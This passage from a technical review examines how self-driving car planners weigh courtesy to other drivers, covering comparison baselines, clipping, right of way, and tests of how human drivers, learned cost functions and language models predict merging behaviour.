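where $T$ is the vehicle's travel time in seconds. A car that took 20 seconds earns a reward of 1.0, and one that took 200 seconds earns about 1.49. The higher reward for long waits is there for fairness, because otherwise the controller could leave one car on the side road indefinitely while a busy main road flowed past. It does not pay to hold a car back just to earn more for it later. Each second of delay adds 0.0027 to the reward, but the controller also discounts future rewards by 2 percent per second, which costs more.

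Yan and colleagues compared the controller with ordinary road signs and with traffic lights run by another learned controller. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that got through within a simulated hour. The percentages in the column headings are the robot cars' share of the traffic.

| Vehicles per hour | Road signs | Courteous, 10% | Courteous, 50% | Courteous, 90% | Learned traffic lights |
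|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 91.1 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| 1,500–2,500 | 72.2 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 96.8 | 88.5 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 59.8 | 74.6 | 85.8 | 91.9 | 77.9 |

Courtesy makes no difference on quiet roads, where hardly anyone has to stop. In heavy traffic it helps a great deal, even when only one car in ten is self-driving. The learned traffic lights do better than the courteous controller at that share, but the controller does better once at least 30 percent of cars are self-driving.

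In the same study, with 10 percent robot cars and 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles per hour, the share of side-road vehicles that got through rose from 74.3 to 95.6 percent, and their median travel time fell by 61 percent. Robot cars on the main road took about 13 seconds longer on average. Human drivers there lost almost no time on average, but those directly behind a stopping robot car slowed down. The main road's disadvantage disappeared as the share of robot cars rose.

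A further test used rush-hour traffic counts from an intersection in Freiburg, Germany, where about a fifth of the vehicles came from the side road. Median travel times barely changed, and the benefit went mainly to the side-road drivers who would have waited longest.

In this study, courtesy is a learned rule for giving up priority to improve traffic flow. The controller does not estimate how a stop would affect the driver behind. A planner with a courtesy term for that driver might not stop, even if stopping would release a long queue on the side road.

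Yan and colleagues accept the delay to robot cars partly because they expect passengers to mind waiting less than drivers do. This is plausible for passengers who are reading or working, but they did not test it. Jiang and colleagues object to planners that ignore how urgent a journey is, citing a lawyer whose Tesla drove him to hospital while he had a blood clot in his lungs. Yan and colleagues' simulation also treats a stopped robot car as an opening that side-road drivers can use, but a real driver may hesitate, unsure whether the car is about to move.

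In *Towards Socially Responsive Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a single self-driving car, with no central controller, to turn left at an intersection without signals by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. An adjustable setting, the coordination tendency, determines how readily the car coordinates with surrounding traffic. The car also infers each driver's style from their recent movements. They found that in simulation the car made better decisions and behaved more socially, which may benefit safety and traffic flow. But the simulated human drivers, including those whose movements were used to train the system to recognise driving styles, all followed one standard car-following formula with different parameters. Real drivers are likely to vary in ways that the formula does not cover.

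### Courtesy as lower risk

The planner of Zhang and colleagues, which limits collision risk and also penalises it, shows how courtesy can cost the robot car almost nothing. Their measure starts from the distance between two cars:

$$h = \Delta x^2 + (\Delta y/\tau)^2 - D_s^2$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along and across the road, $\tau$ rescales the sideways distance and $D_s$ is the required safety distance. Leaving out a small margin for the time between updates, the risk is

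$$H = -\dot h - \gamma h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a constant. The risk is above zero when the gap is closing too fast for the room that remains.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 1$, the safety distance is 5 metres and the robot car is approaching a car straight ahead at 5 m/s. At 20 metres, $h$ is 375 and falling by 200 per second, so the risk is −175 and the plan is allowed. At 10 metres, $h$ is 75 and falling by 100 per second, so the risk is 25, which breaks the limit. When several cars are nearby, the planner counts only the highest risk.

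The courtesy penalty is this risk multiplied by a weight $P_S$. Since no permitted plan has a risk above zero, the penalty is in effect a bonus for extra room, and it keeps growing as the gap widens. If both cars in the example drive at the same speed, widening the gap from 20 to 30 metres lowers the risk from −375 to −875. In the cost functions of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, the benefit of extra distance fades quickly once the cars are far apart.

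Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated motorway with a target speed of 15 m/s. As they raised $P_S$, the smallest distance between the robot car and its neighbours increased. They then set $P_S$ to 0.25 and compared the courteous planner with one that had the same risk limit but no courtesy penalty, and with an existing planner called Batch MPC.

| Planner | Average speed (m/s) | Distance in 30 seconds (m) |
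|---|---|---|
| Courteous | 14.96 | 446.09 |
| Risk limit only | 14.89 | 441.89 |
| Batch MPC | 13.80 | 414.60 |

The comparison with the second planner isolates the effect of the courtesy penalty. The courteous car left more room and still travelled about 4 metres, or 1 percent, further in 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it looked for open stretches of road, where it could go faster, instead of getting stuck in narrow gaps. The difference in distance is too small to show that courtesy makes a car faster, but it suggests that leaving more room need not slow the car down.

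That conclusion applies to cruising and overtaking on an uncrowded motorway. A car merging into dense traffic may find no open stretch, and more room for one driver usually means a longer wait for another. Zhang and colleagues also inferred other drivers' comfort from distance alone and did not measure how much anyone braked.

Another test placed the robot car among vehicles recorded on US 101, a motorway in California. At one point, the cars on either side were driving close to the lane markings, and the robot car travelled along the dashed line between two lanes. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the best way to be courteous to both neighbours. It keeps the robot car as far as possible from each of them, but it also partly blocks two lanes for a driver coming up behind, which the risk measure does not take into account.

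## The comparison case, or how well the other driver would have done otherwise

A planner can predict the other driver's cost under its own plan. The comparison cost, $C_H^{alt}$, depends on what the designers imagine the robot car doing instead, and they can't settle that by measurement. Sun and colleagues thought the right choice might depend on the driving situation, and they tried three alternatives.

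### Three imagined situations

In the absent-car comparison, the robot car is not on the road at all, and the other driver plans without it:

$$C_H^{alt} = \min_{u_H} C_H(x,u_H).$$

In the helpful-car comparison, the robot car is there but acts only for the other driver's benefit. The calculation picks both cars' motions to make that one driver's cost as low as possible:

$$C_H^{alt} = \min_{u_H,\,u_R} C_H(x,u_R,u_H).$$

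The robot car might brake so that the other driver can change lanes in front of it, for example, or block a third vehicle.

In the carry-on comparison, the robot car keeps doing what it was already doing, and the other driver adapts to that:

$$C_H^{alt} = \min_{u_H} C_H(x,u_R^{t-1},u_H).$$

Here $u_R^{t-1}$ is the robot car's steering and pedal input from the previous planning step, repeated over the whole horizon.

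Sun and colleagues call the absent-car comparison very generous to the other driver, since the robot car is in fact on the road. They doubt that the helpful-car comparison is the fairest, because the robot car may have a passenger whose needs count too. They try to account for the passenger with the carry-on comparison. Their example is a car that keeps its current speed, but their formula repeats the last input, so a car that was braking would keep braking in the comparison.

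The carry-on comparison never gives a lower cost than the helpful-car comparison, because the helpful car could also choose to carry on. A higher comparison cost lets the robot car inconvenience the other driver more before the courtesy term rises above zero.

### The right turn

In the lane changes and the left turn, the other driver continues undisturbed under all three comparisons. Sun and colleagues therefore added a scenario in which the comparisons differ. The other driver wants to turn right, and the robot car is coming straight on from their left. The driver can turn at once if the robot car is absent or yields to be helpful, but has to slow down if it keeps its speed.

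With the absent-car or helpful-car comparison, the courteous robot car brakes and lets the other driver turn. With the carry-on comparison, it goes first, because the other driver already has to slow down in the comparison case. Going first makes them no worse off, so the courtesy term stays at zero, and braking would only raise the robot car's own cost.

The choice of comparison case can determine whether the robot car yields, as an invented example shows. Suppose going first gives the robot car a cost of 2 and the other driver a cost of 8, while yielding gives the robot car a cost of 5 and the other driver a cost of 3. With a courtesy weight of λ and a comparison cost of 3, going first totals 2 + 5λ and yielding totals 5, so the robot car yields once λ exceeds 0.6. With a comparison cost of 8, the totals are 2 and 5 whatever the value of λ, so the robot car never yields.

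### The blocked lane

Sun and colleagues used the helpful-car comparison in a scenario where an obstacle blocks the robot car's lane on a two-way road. The car has to use the oncoming lane, where the other driver is approaching. The selfish car pulls out first and makes the driver brake, while the courteous car waits for the driver to pass.

The researchers then added a third vehicle behind the robot car. This vehicle reacts to the robot car and could get in the oncoming driver's way. The robot car is courteous only to the oncoming driver. With a high enough λ, it backs up to block the third vehicle, holds it there until the oncoming driver has passed, and then drives around the obstacle.

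This behaviour follows from comparing the robot car with a perfectly helpful one, which would hold the third vehicle back. A robot car that lets the third vehicle through leaves the driver worse off than in that comparison, so it incurs a penalty for what the third vehicle does. In the absent-car comparison, no robot car holds the third vehicle back, so if that vehicle would have pulled out anyway, the actual robot car incurs no penalty for letting it.

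The helpful-car comparison thus counts a withheld favour as a harm. This undermines the responsibility-based defence of clipping, which depends on treating the two differently. In research on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues showed that a different comparison, with the starting state, can also lead to meddling. In their example, an agent in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant is penalised for irreversible departures from that state, so it takes a dish off the belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it.

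Sun and colleagues caution that the blocking manoeuvre may not be practical on real roads. They suggest it could be useful in special situations where humans have priority over all other autonomous agents, and they specify that the blocked vehicle has no human driver. If a person were driving it, a robot car reversing towards them would be alarming and discourteous.

### When the comparison makes no difference

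A simpler courtesy term would be the other driver's cost, with nothing subtracted. Sun and colleagues rejected this because it would penalise the robot car even for costs the car did nothing to cause, which they thought might make it too conservative. They did not test this claim. A short argument, not in their paper, shows that it holds only when clipping takes effect.

Within one planning step, $C_H^{alt}$ is the same for every candidate plan. Without clipping, the total cost of a plan is

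$$C_{self} + \lambda\,(C_H - C_H^{alt}) = C_{self} + \lambda\, C_H - \lambda\, C_H^{alt}.$$

The last term lowers every plan's total by the same amount, so it cannot change which plan has the lowest total. Suppose the other driver is stuck behind a lorry and has a cost of 50 whatever the robot car does. The simpler term adds 50λ to every plan's total, but a penalty that is the same for every plan, however large, doesn't make the robot car drive more cautiously.

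*Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) makes a similar observation about a planner that includes a cost for disturbing a vehicle with the right of way. If that vehicle's cost is already high and the robot car's behaviour does not raise it, the best plan is still for the robot car to pass first.

Clipping can change the robot car's choice only if some plan brings the other driver's cost below the comparison cost. With the helpful-car comparison, no plan can do this, because the comparison cost is already the lowest that any behaviour of the robot car could produce. The courtesy term therefore acts exactly like λ times the other driver's cost, which is the version that Sun and colleagues rejected.

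The same is true of the absent-car comparison when there are only two cars. The robot car enters the other driver's cost through the safety feature, $e^{-d}$, which is never negative. Removing the robot car can therefore only lower the cost of any motion the driver might choose, so no plan can leave the driver better off than in the comparison case. This explains why the two comparisons led to the same behaviour in the right turn. The equivalence can fail when a third vehicle reacts to the robot car, because the robot car's presence may then make the other driver better off.

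The earlier merge example shows the effect on the totals. Its three plans leave the other driver with costs of 9, 5 and 3.

| Plan | Nothing subtracted | Comparison cost of 3 | Comparison cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in tightly | 2 + 9λ | 2 + 6λ | 2 + 4λ |
| Merge with a larger gap | 4 + 5λ | 4 + 2λ | 4 |
| Merge behind | 7 + 3λ | 7 | 7 |

With nothing subtracted, the car switches to the larger gap at λ = 0.5 and to merging behind at λ = 1.5, just as it does with a comparison cost of 3. With a comparison cost of 5, it still switches to the larger gap at 0.5 but keeps that choice at any higher λ. Merging behind would lower the other driver's cost by another 2, but the courtesy term is already zero for the larger gap and clipping keeps it from going lower. In the carry-on case, the comparison cost could be 5 if the robot car's existing course would already have slowed the other driver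 a little. If the comparison cost were 9, all three courtesy terms would be zero and the car would cut in tightly, as a selfish car would.

In the merge example, clipping ruled out the fourth plan when the comparison cost was 3. In that plan, the robot car holds back a third car, which leaves the other driver with a cost of 1. The helpful-car comparison lowers the comparison cost to 1, and the robot car then chooses the plan once λ exceeds 1.25, as it would without clipping.

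Sun and colleagues' worry about conservative behaviour is therefore justified for the carry-on comparison. In the right turn, a car that counts the other driver's full cost yields once λ exceeds 0.6, whereas a car with the carry-on comparison never yields. The worry can also be justified for the absent-car comparison when other vehicles react to the robot car. It is mistaken for the helpful-car comparison. The planner in *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the other car's own reward as its courtesy reward, with nothing subtracted. Adding a helpful-car comparison would not change the planner's choices.

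The argument assumes exact optimisation, but Sun and colleagues solve the problem approximately. Their planner could therefore overestimate the comparison cost, and clipping would then take effect by accident. The argument also assumes that the planner calculates the comparison once per planning step, from the current situation. If a learned driving policy added up courtesy penalties over a whole journey and recalculated the comparison at each moment, its earlier actions would affect later comparisons, and the subtracted amounts would no longer cancel out.

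The comparison cost also matters when the size of the courtesy term is important in itself. A strict rule that the other driver must be no worse off depends entirely on the comparison, and so does any report of how much inconvenience a car has caused.

### How a disturbance becomes part of the comparison

With two cars, the carry-on comparison is the only one of the three that can change the robot car's choice. One weakness is that the planner recalculates it at every step, so "carrying on" means repeating whatever the robot car did a tenth of a second ago, even if that was the start of a disturbance.

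Suppose the robot car brakes gently in front of another driver because its passenger wants to look at a view. Without the robot car, the other driver's cost would be 3 at every step (again an invented number). With the robot car there, their cost rises as the gap shrinks.

| Step | Driver's cost if the robot car repeats its last input | Driver's cost under the plan | Courtesy term, carry-on | Courtesy term, absent car |
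|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: starts to brake | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: keeps braking | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3: keeps braking | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

With the carry-on comparison, the robot car incurs a penalty for starting to brake but none for continuing, and it gains nothing by releasing the brake. If releasing the brake at step 3 would lower the other driver's cost to 5, which is 4 below the comparison cost, clipping would still set the courtesy term to zero, the same as if the car kept braking. Without clipping, the courtesy term would include the improvement and favor releasing the brake. The fault therefore comes from combining clipping with a comparison that keeps changing.

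The problem is milder if carrying on means keeping the current speed. The robot car then incurs a penalty for any further braking that makes the driver worse off, but not for the speed it has already lost. After slowing from 15 to 12 metres per second, it is compared with a car that continues at 12.

The carry-on comparison resembles what Krakovna and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. They point out that the simplest version misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact just afterwards. By the time it falls off the end and breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both cases. They fix this by predicting what follows from each situation at the moment the agent acts, so that the penalty for putting the vase on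 the belt includes the later breakage. A car's planner already predicts ahead in this way, but a one-second horizon misses most of the effects of gentle braking.

Looking further ahead would still not give the car a reason to undo a disturbance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which could let in wind that knocks over a vase. With the stepwise comparison, the agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no incentive to close it. Similarly, if a robot car receives the full penalty when it starts to brake, the courtesy term gives it no reason to stop braking.

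A planner could instead fix the comparison at the start of the manoeuvre. In the braking example, it would keep comparing the robot car with a car that had never braked, and all three steps would count. However, Krakovna and colleagues found that a fixed comparison can lead an agent to undo its own work. Their agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt, then puts it back to match the comparison case. A robot car that earned a single reward for reaching its target lane might likewise merge and then leave again. The cost function of Sun and colleagues partly guards against this because it counts distance to the goal at every moment, so the cost would rise again if the car left the lane. A fixed comparison also becomes less reliable over time, since the planner has to imagine an ever longer stretch of driving that never happened.

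Lindner and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparisons based on inaction. If a system driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. They consider it an open problem to design safe comparisons for tasks that need continuous control.

The carry-on comparison has this defect whenever the robot car needs to react. Suppose it is approaching the other driver from behind and has not started braking. If it carried on, it would hit them or force them to swerve, so the comparison cost is very high. Almost any other plan then has a courtesy term of zero, including braking late and ending up uncomfortably close.

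### Where right of way comes in

Sun and colleagues do not say who has priority in the right-turn scenario, although most people would want to know this before judging either car. If the robot car is on the main road, other drivers expect it to go first, and *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* warns that unnecessary stops at intersections might cause rear-end accidents. If the other driver has priority, the robot car should wait. None of the three comparisons distinguishes between these situations.

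One solution is to compare the robot car's plan with what the rules of the road lead others to expect of it. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, use a comparison of this kind to measure how far one road user is responsible for another's movements. They call the expected action the *move de rigueur*. Their measure looks at the range of accelerations the other person could choose without a collision. If $V$ is the size of that range, the responsibility is approximately

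$$\frac{V_{expected} - V_{actual}}{V_{expected}}.$$

The result is positive when an action leaves the other person fewer options than expected, which the researchers call assertive, and negative when it leaves more, which they call courteous. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and reduces the pedestrian's options by 30 percent, for a score of 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and increases the robot's options by 10 percent, for a score of −0.1. Unlike the clipped courtesy term, this measure counts making someone better off as courteous.

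The expected action in this example is to keep the same speed and direction, but George and colleagues suggest that it could instead come from models of social behaviour or traffic rules. In their simulation of one pedestrian meeting two others head-on, stepping aside is courteous if everyone is expected to hold their course. But if everyone is expected to move to the left, stepping to the right is assertive because it takes up space that should have been free. Designers still have to choose a sensible expectation. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) assumes that every agent is expected to stay still, which suits its simple grid world better than motorway driving.

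The same idea works for the courtesy term. If the robot car has priority in the right turn, the comparison case is that it drives on. The comparison cost is then 8, and the robot car goes first. If the other driver has priority, the comparison case is that the robot car yields. The comparison cost is then 3, and the robot car yields once λ exceeds 0.6. A rule-based comparison also helps with gradual disturbances. A car that brakes for no good reason is still expected to keep up with traffic, so its own braking does not become the new standard. But once a car has cut in, it is expected to continue in its new lane, so the comparison no longer reflects the cut-in.

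With clipping, though, this comparison gives a robot car that has priority no reason to let anyone in. Courtesy then means little more than respecting others' priority, whereas people often call drivers courteous for giving way when they don't have to.

A planner can also account for right of way through its weights. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025) converts each road user's priority into a number between −1 and 1, which influences the planner's decisions. At a four-way stop, for example, a pedestrian on the crossing gets the highest value. A courtesy term could similarly use a low λ when the robot car has priority and a high one when it does not.

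Unlike a rule-based comparison, a lower weight still lets the robot car yield when waiting would give the other driver a high cost. With λ at 0.3, the robot car in the right turn goes first, because going first totals 3.5 and yielding totals 5. If waiting gave the other driver a cost of 18 instead of 8, going first would total 6.5 and the robot car would yield. With the rule-based comparison, the comparison cost would also rise to 18, so the robot car would still go first.

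Speidel, Phan-Huu and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Planning for Automated Driving in Intersection Scenarios using Driver Models*, measure both progress and courtesy against a plan in which the robot car stops before the intersection. They treat stopping as the most courteous option and the one with the least progress. The planner can always calculate this simple reference point, but the reference point is the same whether or not the robot car has priority. Stopping also suits crossing traffic better than the driver behind, who has to stop too.

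In *Comfortable Priority Handling with Predictive Velocity Optimization for Intersection Crossings*, Puphal, Probst and colleagues (2023) describe a planner that uses right of way to predict how other cars will accelerate and brake. They report a good balance between risk and comfort even when other cars ignore the priority rules. In a planner with a courtesy term, however, predicting that the other driver will give way does not determine whether the robot car should be penalized for it. The predicted braking raises that driver's cost whoever has priority, so the comparison or the weight must also account for right of way.

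## Predicting how the other driver will respond

The courtesy term is only as good as the planner's model of the other driver. Sun and colleagues simplified that model by assuming that the robot car knows the other driver's cost function, including how much that driver minds braking compared with losing speed. They also assumed that the other driver chooses the best response to the robot car's plan and never tries to change that plan.

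The best-response assumption excludes a lot of ordinary driving, in which people try to influence the other car. A driver may speed up to close a gap, hoping that the merging car will give up, or drop back early to invite it in. The assumption also gives the other driver more information than people have, because the modeled driver responds to all of the robot car's steering and pedal inputs over the next second, while a real driver sees only what the car has done so far.

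Recent surveys treat predicting the other driver's response as the weak point of leader-follower planning. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes modeling the follower as the main burden of this approach, because the model has to capture the person's intentions, preferences and delay in responding. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that a leader-follower planner for merging in dense traffic needs reliable models of how followers respond.

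### Solving for one car at a time

The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the true leader-follower plan by checking the follower's best response to every action the leader could take. If several responses are equally good for the follower, the controller assumes the follower will choose the one that is best for the leader.

Sun and colleagues' method alternates between the cars, solving for one car's motion while holding the other's fixed, and it can miss that plan. When the method converges, each car's plan is the best response to the other's, a Nash equilibrium.

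The merge from the start of this reference shows the difference, with a few more invented numbers.

| Robot car | Other driver | Selfish cost | Courtesy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges behind | Holds speed | 7 | 0 |
| Merges behind | Brakes | 9 | 3 |
| Cuts in | Holds speed | 22 | 20 |
| Cuts in | Brakes | 5 | 4 |

The other driver's best response is to brake if the robot car cuts in and to hold speed if it merges behind. A robot car acting as a true leader therefore compares 5 + 4λ for cutting in with 7 for merging behind, and cuts in only if λ is below 0.5.

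The alternating method's answer depends on its starting guess. If it starts with the other driver holding speed, cutting in totals 22 + 20λ, so the robot car plans to merge behind. The driver's best reply is to hold speed, and the procedure stops. This happens even at λ = 0, so the car is as timid as one with a fixed forecast. If the method starts with the driver braking, it compares 5 + 4λ for cutting in with 9 + 3λ for merging behind, and the car cuts in until λ exceeds 4. The calculation holds the braking fixed, so it leaves out that the driver would not need to brake if the car merged behind.

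The example with two plans per driver probably overstates the problem. Real inputs vary continuously, and for small changes the alternating method gets the courtesy term right because the other driver's response drops out of that part of the calculation. The method leaves out only the robot car's own gain from shifting the other driver's motion, so the simulated cars may have driven less aggressively than the stated objective would have made them.

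*Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) explains that the leader in a leader-follower game can always do at least as well as in a Nash solution, but the follower has no such guarantee. *ALGAMES* (2019), which presents a fast solver for problems with several vehicles, shows a leader-follower solution in which a slow car cuts in front of a fast one. When each car's objective depends only on its own motion, the leader can ignore the risk of a collision and leave the follower to avoid it. The paper reports that Nash solutions produce more natural driving. Adding a courtesy term is another way to address the problem.

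### When the response is uncertain

*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, by Wang, Sun, Tomizuka and Zhan, drops the assumption that the other driver always picks the best response. Better responses are only more likely:

$$P(u_H \mid x, u_R) \propto e^{\beta R_H(x,u_R,u_H)}$$

where $R_H$ is the other driver's reward and β sets how closely they follow it. At β = 0 every response is equally likely, and as β grows the model approaches a perfect best response. Wang and colleagues set β to 1, so a response whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely.

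The robot car's selfish reward is then an average over the possible responses. In its courtesy reward, $e^{-D_{KL}}$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{u_H} P_{alone}(u_H)\,\ln\frac{P_{alone}(u_H)}{P_{with}(u_H)}$$

where $P_{alone}$ is the distribution without the robot car and $P_{with}$ is the distribution with it.

Suppose a driver on their own has a 90 percent chance of keeping their speed and a 10 percent chance of braking, and the robot car's plan makes the two equally likely. Then

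$$D_{KL} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

and the courtesy reward is about 0.69.

The same calculation shows that the measure can heavily penalise a favour, such as holding back a third vehicle. Suppose that vehicle makes the other driver equally likely to brake or keep speed, and the robot car's help raises the chance of keeping speed to 90 percent. The divergence is then about 0.51 and the courtesy reward about 0.60, so the favour scores worse than the disturbance did.

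The probabilistic version can also miss harm. If the robot car follows so closely that every possible response becomes five units worse for the driver, the differences between the responses stay the same, and so do their probabilities, so the courtesy reward remains at 1. The cost-based term of Sun and colleagues would include the full five units. But the probabilistic version needs only a forecast of what people will do with and without the robot car. A planner could get that from a prediction model trained on recorded traffic, even if nobody had worked out what those drivers cared about.

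### Courtesy at a roundabout

Wang and colleagues simulated a robot car joining an American roundabout while another car was already in it. They took the starting positions and speeds from recorded traffic. The robot car followed one of three policies: the selfish reward alone, the courtesy reward alone, or a "confidence" reward for making the other car's response easy to predict. Confidence depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely responses, so a 90/10 split scores higher than a 50/50 split.

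| Policy | Mean distance between the cars (m) | Interaction time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.74 | 4.63 |
| Courteous | 10.26 | 4.38 |
| Confident | 5.74 | 5.24 |

The courteous car sped up to clear the way when it started nearer than the other car to the point where their paths crossed. When it started level or further back, it braked and let the other car through. The confident car instead slowed down to block the other car when ahead and chased it when behind.

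Wang and colleagues call the courteous policy the safest and most efficient of the three. The larger distance at least partly supports the safety claim. The efficiency claim is weaker because the interaction time ends when the first car passes the crossing point. If the robot car brakes and the other car goes through quickly, the recorded time is short no matter how long the robot car then waits. The courteous policy also optimises courtesy alone, with no weight on the robot car's own progress, so these results do not show the effect of a moderate courtesy weight.

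The other car was also idealized. It had the robot car's exact plan and responded purely as a follower. On a real roundabout, a driver may brake for a car that is about to give way but has not yet slowed down. Both cars then lose time, and the planner has predicted neither the braking nor the delay.

### How people merge with each other

The best evidence on the best-response assumption comes from an experiment in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023). Nine pairs of people drove simulated cars, one per person, at about 10 m/s towards a point where two roads joined. They could accelerate and brake but not steer, and neither driver had right of way. They were told to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and they would have crashed in every trial if neither had reacted. The two drivers could communicate only through the movement of their cars.

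Each pair of drivers drove 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions ten times each, for 990 trials across all pairs. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) reports that 28 of these trials ended in a collision. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and reports that both drivers changed speed substantially in 53.0 percent of trials.

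That figure alone does not refute the leader-follower model, since a leader can also change speed as part of its plan. Other findings are harder to reconcile with it:

- Some drivers hardly ever reacted and left their partner to resolve the conflict. In other pairs, both contributed.
- The same people in the same starting conditions behaved differently from one trial to the next. In one pair, the gap at the merge point ranged from 0 to 9 metres within a single condition. With a fixed cost function and exact best responses, identical starts should lead to identical outcomes.
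- People held their acceleration roughly constant for a while and then changed it at distinct moments, whereas the simulated driver of Sun and colleagues optimises afresh every tenth of a second.

Which driver went first was still far from random. Mohammad and colleagues found that each extra metre of projected lead at the merge point roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. For a given lead, being 0.8 m/s faster cut those odds by a factor of about 14. This is because when two cars are due to arrive together, the slower one must already be closer to the merge point, and the closer car tended to go first.

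Siebinga and colleagues explain the behaviour with a model in which each driver perceives a risk of collision based on their own plan and where they believe the other car will be. The driver changes the plan only when the risk exceeds a personal threshold, or after it has stayed low for some time. With thresholds fitted to each person, the model reproduced which driver contributed more and had 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials, compared with 28 in the experiment. It only partly reproduced the effect of speed on who went first. The researchers chose ten of its parameters by hand.

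If people do drive by thresholds, a planner that predicts best responses will wrongly expect small, early adjustments as the robot car edges over. A driver below their threshold does nothing at first, then brakes harder later. Suppose the robot car pulls in 15 metres ahead of a driver who is going 5 m/s faster. If the driver brakes at once, they need a deceleration of about 0.8 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If they start a second later, they need 1.25 m/s², about 50 percent more, and the courtesy term will have underestimated their discomfort.

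The experiment was limited to 18 mostly young participants, who viewed the road from above. Both drivers were human, and people may treat a robot car differently. *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework* (Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov, 2025) extended the threshold model to motorway merging. The accompanying dataset, *Data underlying the publication* (2025), contains 900 merges in nine scenarios. Both drivers are simulated, so the dataset shows what the model predicts and is not new evidence about people.

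Mohammad and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose language models could simulate human drivers in the same merge. Once a second, they gave OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, the cars' positions and speeds and asked for an acceleration plan. With the standard prompt, neither model reproduced the effect of speed on who goes first among human drivers. Gemini kept an average gap of 3.84 metres, close to the human average of 3.85, but collided in 25 percent of trials. Newer language models might do better, but any driver model that matches people on average can still be badly wrong in the encounters where a prediction matters most.

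### Testing a learned cost function

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) more directly tested the assumption that the robot car knows the other driver's cost function. They rebuilt the driver model that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2016 and applied it to drone recordings of German motorways. They tried to learn a separate cost function from each of 5,581 lane changes to the left, but the learning procedure failed for 2,302 of them.

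In each of the other 3,279 cases, a simulated driver with the learned cost function faced the situation that the function had been learned from. It also knew exactly where all the surrounding vehicles would go. These were about the easiest conditions possible, and every human driver in the recordings had changed lanes safely.

| What the simulated driver did | Share |
|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 40.2% |
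| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

These figures overstate the case against learned cost functions in general. The simulated driver planned only 0.2 seconds ahead, compared with one second in the work by Sun and colleagues, and a driver with such a short horizon will often notice a hazard too late. The researchers also had to guess each person's preferred speed, and used the highest speed in the recording. The test concerned when people change lane, not whether they make room for someone else. It still shows that a cost function learned from real driving can predict that driving poorly, so a planner's designers need to check the predictions separately.

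A single cost function would not describe every driver accurately, even if it described the average driver well. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that most drivers put a high priority on avoiding risk in front and behind, but differed in how they weighed speed, comfort and their effect on others.

### Working out who will give way

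A planner can infer the other driver's role from how they drive. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), Tian, Sun and colleagues, who include three of the 2018 courtesy paper's four authors, model the human as either a leader or a follower. A leader chooses a motion expecting the robot car to adapt to it. The robot car predicts what a driver in each role would probably do, compares this with what the driver has just done, and updates the probability of each role.

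It also estimates β, to measure how well the model fits. If the driver's behaviour matches neither role, the estimate of β falls, almost any response becomes plausible, and the safety system goes back to guarding against everything the other car could physically do. In tests on simulated and recorded traffic, this approach made the safety system less cautious than one that always plans for the worst case.

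A robot car can protect against collisions by planning for the worst case, which determines how much room it needs. Courtesy has no equally simple fallback, because planning for the worst case doesn't show which plan the other driver would mind least.

*Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to a car whose lane is ending. The planner estimates from each driver's recent motion whether that driver intends to proceed or yield, then chooses among 162 possible trajectories, including some that abort a lane change halfway. It merged successfully in 97.5 percent of tests against traffic recorded on US 101. But the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the self-driving car does, so the result shows that the planner can find a safe gap in traffic that doesn't react to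 it, but gives little evidence of how well it predicts drivers' reactions.

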